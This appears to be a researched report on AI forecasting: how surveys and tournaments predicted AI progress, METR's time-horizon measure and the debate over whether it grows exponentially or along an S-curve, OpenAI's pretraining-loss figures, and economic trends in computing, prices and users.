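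Combining the forecasts helped more. The median of all participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. A median also cannot remove an error that most of the group shares, as happened on AI.

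The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

### What researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its 2023 survey received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

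In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. But when AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view, and that the wording of a question can change the forecast more than a year of news does.

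The Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. The second round questioned 277 AI experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The rest came from industry, economics and policy think tanks.

For LEAP's first results, experts were asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. Their forecasts were 23% for the "rapid" scenario and 28% for the "slow" one. The institute initially reported these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario, but someone could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement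 of the panel.

### How the newer forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked LEAP forecasts against events. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, included his own forecasts, which were higher than most panellists' on both FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

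| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |

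The panel underestimated AI's capabilities, including METR's time horizon, as well as its revenue and use. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

One group did better on benchmarks when AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses the answers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These respondents were unusually bullish, with a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Their 2025 forecasts also looked only a year ahead. The organisers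 repeated the survey for 2026, but nobody can score all the answers until the year ends.

The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

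Company leaders were the main group that expected progress too soon. Todd found that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for famous predictions, with one success, the Olympiad gold medal, among five settled cases. The four failures include forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five cases are far too few to estimate a hit rate, especially since the site picks the "loudest" predictions, but they show that people have also overestimated AI.

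### The mathematics forecasts

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, or about 29 years away. An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

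Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having a new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

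In October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing time, so OpenAI could make thousands of attempts, and a 6% success rate produced more than 200 solutions. A researcher who instead pictured an AI working on one famous problem could reasonably have thought success unlikely.

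On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. Less than two weeks later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted those that people or AI systems had resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, which is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

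That is more than 60 times the average rate of those 34 years, but it was a sudden jump and gives no doubling time. Only 68 problems are left, and at the same pace they would be solved in about 13 months, so the number solved per year must eventually fall even if AI keeps improving. The remaining problems are probably also harder.

The jump contradicts the suggestion by some mathematicians and commentators that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that prove a general statement false. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

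### How far apart forecasters are now

The results in mathematics changed some people's forecasts for AI as a whole. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

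His argument starts from AI's work in mathematics. AI solved well-defined problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, but there is little evidence that it can pose deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand something, while AI companies mostly want a method that works, which they can test by training a model with it. If AI systems can find such methods, they will help build better AI systems, and progress will speed up.

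Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether better software alone can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power and real-world data is roughly fixed (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If researchers need more chips to test their ideas, additional AI researchers, however clever, will soon be waiting for the same machines. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the feedback from better software will probably be strong enough to keep research accelerating.

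The table shows several current forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate by Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows development | 1 in 3 within a year |
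| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AI better than 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost | Median of 2047 |
| LEAP experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

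These forecasts cover different events, but that does not explain the whole spread in their dates. LEAP's milestone excludes physical work and is easier in several ways than Patel's, yet the panel's date is about 20 years later.

The panel's medians also apply only if the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The implied chance that it arrives by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% × 50%). But the panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the breakthroughs in mathematics, and some members may since have changed their minds, as Patel did.

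Another question from the 2022 tournament, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. Anyone who now agrees with Patel would consider both figures far too low.

### Should forecasters correct for past underestimates?

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. Revisions to a good forecast should therefore be hard to predict, with about as many in one direction as the other. Recent revisions to AI forecasts have mostly gone in the same direction. AI Impacts' estimated date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters on LEAP raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters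 raised theirs about twice as much. This suggests that earlier revisions were too small.

Todd's explanation of his own errors strengthens the case because it identifies their causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it equals one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

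In their study of technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that good years tended to follow good years, which gives some independent support for relying on the recent trend. But anyone who had raised their forecasts after the brief jump in internet traffic in 1995 and 1996 would have made them much worse.

A general upward correction would also make some forecasts worse. The tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture would have been even less accurate. The correction would also have worsened the 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts, which were about right, and the widely shared expectation that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP. Forecasters who have already adjusted for their past mistakes would be counting the same evidence twice.

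Even for AI's capabilities, nobody knows how large the correction should be. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was about a third of the score that AI reached. Tripling all his forecasts wouldn't work, because his forecast for 2030 was already 97% and scores can't exceed 100%.

Adjusting forecast dates for past errors causes similar trouble. The researchers' forecast for mathematics was about 28 years too late. Subtracting 28 years from the LEAP experts' median of 2050 gives 2022, which has already passed. The adjustment could instead be proportional, since the actual wait was about a seventeenth of the expected one. Dividing the panel's 24-year wait by 17 gives late 2027, close to what Kokotajlo expects. This sounds more sensible, but it depends entirely on one error in mathematics, where AI can make thousands of attempts and a computer can often check the results.

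A better correction is to change how each forecast is made, by starting from the latest measured trend, using a suitable scale, and giving more probability to early arrival. LEAP's experts put a 25% chance on their milestone happening by 2039, assuming it happens this century. After the misses on mathematics, a company could reasonably prepare for that milestone well before 2039 without treating any particular year as certain.

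## METR's time-horizon curve and the dispute over its shape

Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, so forecasters who extrapolate from the latest trend need a measure that can keep rising as AI improves. METR, a research non-profit, has proposed one called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizons of leading models have doubled every few months since 2019, and METR's chart of them has become the best-known evidence that AI's capabilities are growing exponentially.

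### From timed tasks to a single number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR has since added more tasks, but the procedure is much the same:

1. Researchers collect tasks with a clear goal that a computer can score. The current set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
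2. The researchers pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.
3. Each AI model attempts each task several times.
4. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% and plot it against the model's release date.

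METR (2026), in an analysis by Alexander Barry, gives the equation for the fitted curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, close to what METR's figures for recent models imply. It has a 70% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 30% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. If a new model has twice the horizon and the same slope, its chance of completing a two-hour task rises from 50% to 60%, so a doubling improves the odds on any single task less than one might expect.

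The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI spends working on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's even chance of success at its horizon describes tasks of that length overall, not each individual task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

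The professionals average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task knowing no more about it than a new employee would. METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take. For 29% of the tasks, it uses experts' estimates instead of measured times because nobody attempted the task or too few people succeeded.

### Doubling times and the readings of 2026

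METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision of January 2026, gives three doubling times, depending on the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of this speed-up comes from a change of tasks. On the old set of 170 tasks, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR believes the new tasks reflect a slightly different range of difficulty. But growth also sped up on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

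The next table gives time horizons for some leading models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from METR's January revision.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
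| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter, so the January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high.

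The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is at least several hours but can barely set an upper limit. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

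Near this limit, the method can also give a model a lower score for performing better. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so fitting them makes the curve shallower and moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry found that if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12.

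The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of them. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks at which the model was unusually good.

These problems affect the growth rate much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task were half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the doubling time. For example, METR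 may have hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

A forecaster also has to choose a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours in early 2028 if it doubles every 196 days, in mid-2027 if every 131 days, and in January 2027 if every 89 days. All three dates are well before the original five-year deadline, but the horizon is defined at a 50% success rate, which falls short of what most people mean by automation.

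In November 2026, METR published a harder set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

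### Has growth sped up?

An apparent change in the doubling time could be real or could come from choosing a convenient starting year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date.

Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon as one of the measures, so a straight line means a constant doubling time and any upward bend means superexponential growth. The other measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

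The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a high score on a hard benchmark counts for more than one on an easy benchmark. Epoch AI can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks. But unlike an hour of work, a point on the index has no meaning outside the index.

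Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, much as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. For METR's measure, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, recorded how far off the curve's predictions were over the next six months, added one more model to the data, and repeated the process. This is a much fairer test than asking which curve best fits past data, because a very flexible curve can fit that data closely and still forecast badly.

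Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines predicted these three best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024.

However, several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress moved once to a faster exponential or is still speeding up. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* why many people expect the time horizon to grow superexponentially eventually. A model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish a task of several weeks may need few new skills for one of several months. But *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in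 2026 that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep up that pace once this training made up a large share of their computing budgets.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

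Growth on WeirdML was steady but still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into human working time and finds that the horizon doubled every 4.8 months, rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure is three times METR's estimate for that model, so a horizon in hours means little without the name of the benchmark.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. None of the eight curves had a ceiling either, and Epoch AI did not compare any of them with an S-curve, though its test could have detected a lasting change to a slower pace.

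### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data for the 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, and they concluded that AI's capabilities might soon level off.

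A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated even though the paper does not state it. On the tasks it used at the time, METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before the inflection date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released shortly after. The fitted curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes at that point, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

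METR had already published a higher reading in December 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, although the interval extended down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded the ceiling a few weeks later, with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times as long. METR's newer tasks had raised some recent models' readings by as much as 55%, but even a ceiling 55% higher would be only 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

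The S-curve scored much better than METR's exponential on the paper's own test, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues calculated these errors in raw minutes, on the same data they had used to fit the curve.

Squared errors in minutes give almost all the weight to the newest models. A curve that predicts 10.8 minutes for GPT-4, when the reading is 5.4, is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 29 to the sum of squared errors. An error of just 10% on a reading of 173 minutes adds about 300. The best curve by this measure passes closest to the last few points, even if it badly misses the earlier ones. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the readings, where an error of a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one.

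Testing a curve on the data used to fit it also favours more flexible curves, and an S-curve has three adjustable numbers while an exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their comparison of errors "is not fair". They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their aim was to show that forecasts of it are fragile, rather than to produce a rigorous forecast.

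METR replies that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and that fitting an S-curve to its early part is unreliable because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The earlier example of a quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 shows the same problem, since it looked exponential for its first five years. METR's argument works well against any particular ceiling, and the failure of this one supports it. But it also means that no one could detect a real ceiling from METR's data until the horizon came fairly close to it.

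### Can a series of S-curves keep growth exponential?

Ge and colleagues also offer a model in which capability is the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

If three technologies each grow at the same rate and level off one after another, total capability grows first at three times that rate, then at twice that rate, then at that rate, and finally stops growing. If researchers add a new technology whenever an old one levels off, three are always growing and total capability keeps growing exponentially. When new technologies stop arriving, growth slows in steps.

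Kurzweil made a similar argument about computing, but he treated the arrival of a successor as a law. Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees another breakthrough, and that the METR data cannot show whether to expect one.

They fitted a version with two technologies, the base model and reasoning. The base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. This version's projections nearly matched those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the readings that overturned the simple S-curve do not count against it. METR's January tasks could not test the later projections well, because by then the leading models were beyond the range that those tasks measure reliably.

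The estimate for base models now looks doubtful. OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026 than in any earlier year for which the company has published figures. Base models may well have been levelling off in 2024, as Ge and colleagues thought, but developers found a way to improve them again.

### Equal multiples are not equal progress

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines whether the two rises are equally difficult for AI.

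METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, let the data determine the shape of this relationship instead. They used 26 AI models' results on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI model that can do a typical 2-minute task therefore needs only a little more ability to do a typical 30-minute one.

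To check that this was not just a closer fit to old data, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their model was more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures. The improvement was largest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from around the time of GPT-4. So part of the growth in the time horizon between 2023 and early 2025 represents less progress than growth by the same multiple would elsewhere on the chart.

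Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into hours. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's axis, the two sets of points nearly matched. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how fast AI's ability on these tasks has grown, even though the hours shown for each model may be wrong.

Whether the growth is exponential depends on the unit. The ability scores rise by a roughly constant amount each year, which is linear growth, and the exponential appears when METR converts them to hours of human work. Hours are a reasonable choice because customers care about how much work an AI can do. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length for tasks that take several weeks. The horizon could shoot up without much progress if difficulty levels off at those lengths, or stall while models continue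 to improve if difficulty rises steeply.

### Reliability and real jobs

Critics often ask why METR uses a 50% success rate, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a very similar rate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, because models reach that reliability only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon. A single faulty task could also distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at success rates above 80% but has not measured it.

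The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer scores. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that reading, saying that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of a professional's work, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score.

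METR has also measured part of this gap, in a study its *Notes* describes of code changes that AI agents wrote for a popular programming benchmark. About half of the changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty for AI in other kinds of work as well. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a wide range of economically useful tasks in which the time people needed only weakly predicted whether AI would succeed.

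*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the curve with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, METR-style extrapolations gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks had become too easy for the latest models by then, so the extrapolations convert each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an estimated horizon. The ratios therefore reflect both the messiness of real work and any error in the conversion.

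A constant 33-fold gap would delay the effects of AI by about five doublings, or between one and three years at METR's doubling times, without changing the trend. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If this continues, a company that plans its staffing from METR's curve will be wrong about the growth rate as well as the starting point.

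Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave leading models some of its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its own index.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

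She started from Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She suspected that the recent pace was faster but was not sure, so she raised her estimate to 24 hours. On METR's old tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and extending that rate from Opus 4.5 would have given about 65 hours. Todd often chose a number between the old trend and the new one, and she did the same, staying close to the old trend.

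Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and by early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. The new model's 12-hour horizon was still below her median, but almost ten months remained. If the horizon then doubled only every 196 days, it would reach about 38 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 131 days, it would reach 68 hours, far above her range.

METR's January tasks cannot confirm any of these values because the values are all above 16 hours. But developers have released several more generations of models since February, so 24 hours is almost certainly too low. Cotra was right about the direction, as nearly anyone who extrapolated the trend would have been, but the range she considered 60% likely was probably also too low.

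### Seven times faster, twice as fast, or steady?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, a measure few companies had shared before (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a model with a lower loss has learned more of the patterns in language and code. Loss has no tasks that can become too easy, although it can't fall below the level set by the text's real unpredictability.

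*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of computing power than the last, so a slowdown would have been less surprising than this acceleration.

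The change came late in the data, so the second rate is based on a few models from one company. An anonymous commenter offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The sharp fall could therefore be OpenAI catching up. If so, the rate since February would be as misleading as the growth in internet traffic in 1995 and 1996. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

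Loss also doesn't measure all of AI's progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and made the same distinction. Capability can therefore rise rapidly while loss stays flat, and a sudden fall in loss need not make a model seven times better at anything a customer would notice.

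The other measures show a smaller change or none.

| Measure | Recent pace |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | About 7 times as fast since February 2026 |
| Capabilities at Anthropic | About twice as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.3–3) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No matching break in the trend |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Steady up to October 2026 |

The estimate for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared progress since October 2025 with the previous year and a half, and concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

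METR has offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing a long answer. A model that makes good use of many intermediate steps can score well on benchmarks without being especially good at predicting the next word, so loss and benchmark scores need not speed up together.

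Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 is the clearest evidence against a general acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains.

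## AI in the economy since 2022: computing, prices, users and output

METR's curve and OpenAI's loss figures measure what AI models can do. A company judging whether AI is becoming more important also needs to know how much computing power developers are buying, what AI costs, how many people use it and whether it adds to output. These quantities have grown at very different rates since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

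The table compares them. The figures for computing power come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the price of reaching a given benchmark score. The revenue figures come from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the latest user count comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The electricity figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The figures for growth in American productivity, or output per hour of work, come from ITIF, a think tank in Washington (2025).

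| Quantity | Period | Change per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a leading model | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Year to October 2026 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | Since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
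| Price of a given benchmark score | Since 2023 | Falls 13-fold | Halves every 3.2 months |
| OpenAI's weekly users | November 2023 to October 2025 | 3-fold | 8 months |
| OpenAI's weekly users | October 2025 to September 2026 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Electricity used by data centres | 2025 to 2030 (projected) | 16% | 4.8 years |
| American output per hour of work | Since 2007 | 1.6% | 44 years |

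The last row covers the whole economy, and AI has so far contributed little to it. Even without that row, the times range from about three months to almost five years.

### Computing power and chip sales

Developers have increased the computing power used to train leading models roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. They ran more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones. Training costs rose more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar bought more computing power.

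This trend has lasted longer than most in the table, but a small error in its annual rate becomes a large one over several years. Epoch AI's range of 4-fold to 6-fold growth a year implies between 256-fold and about 1,300-fold growth over four years.

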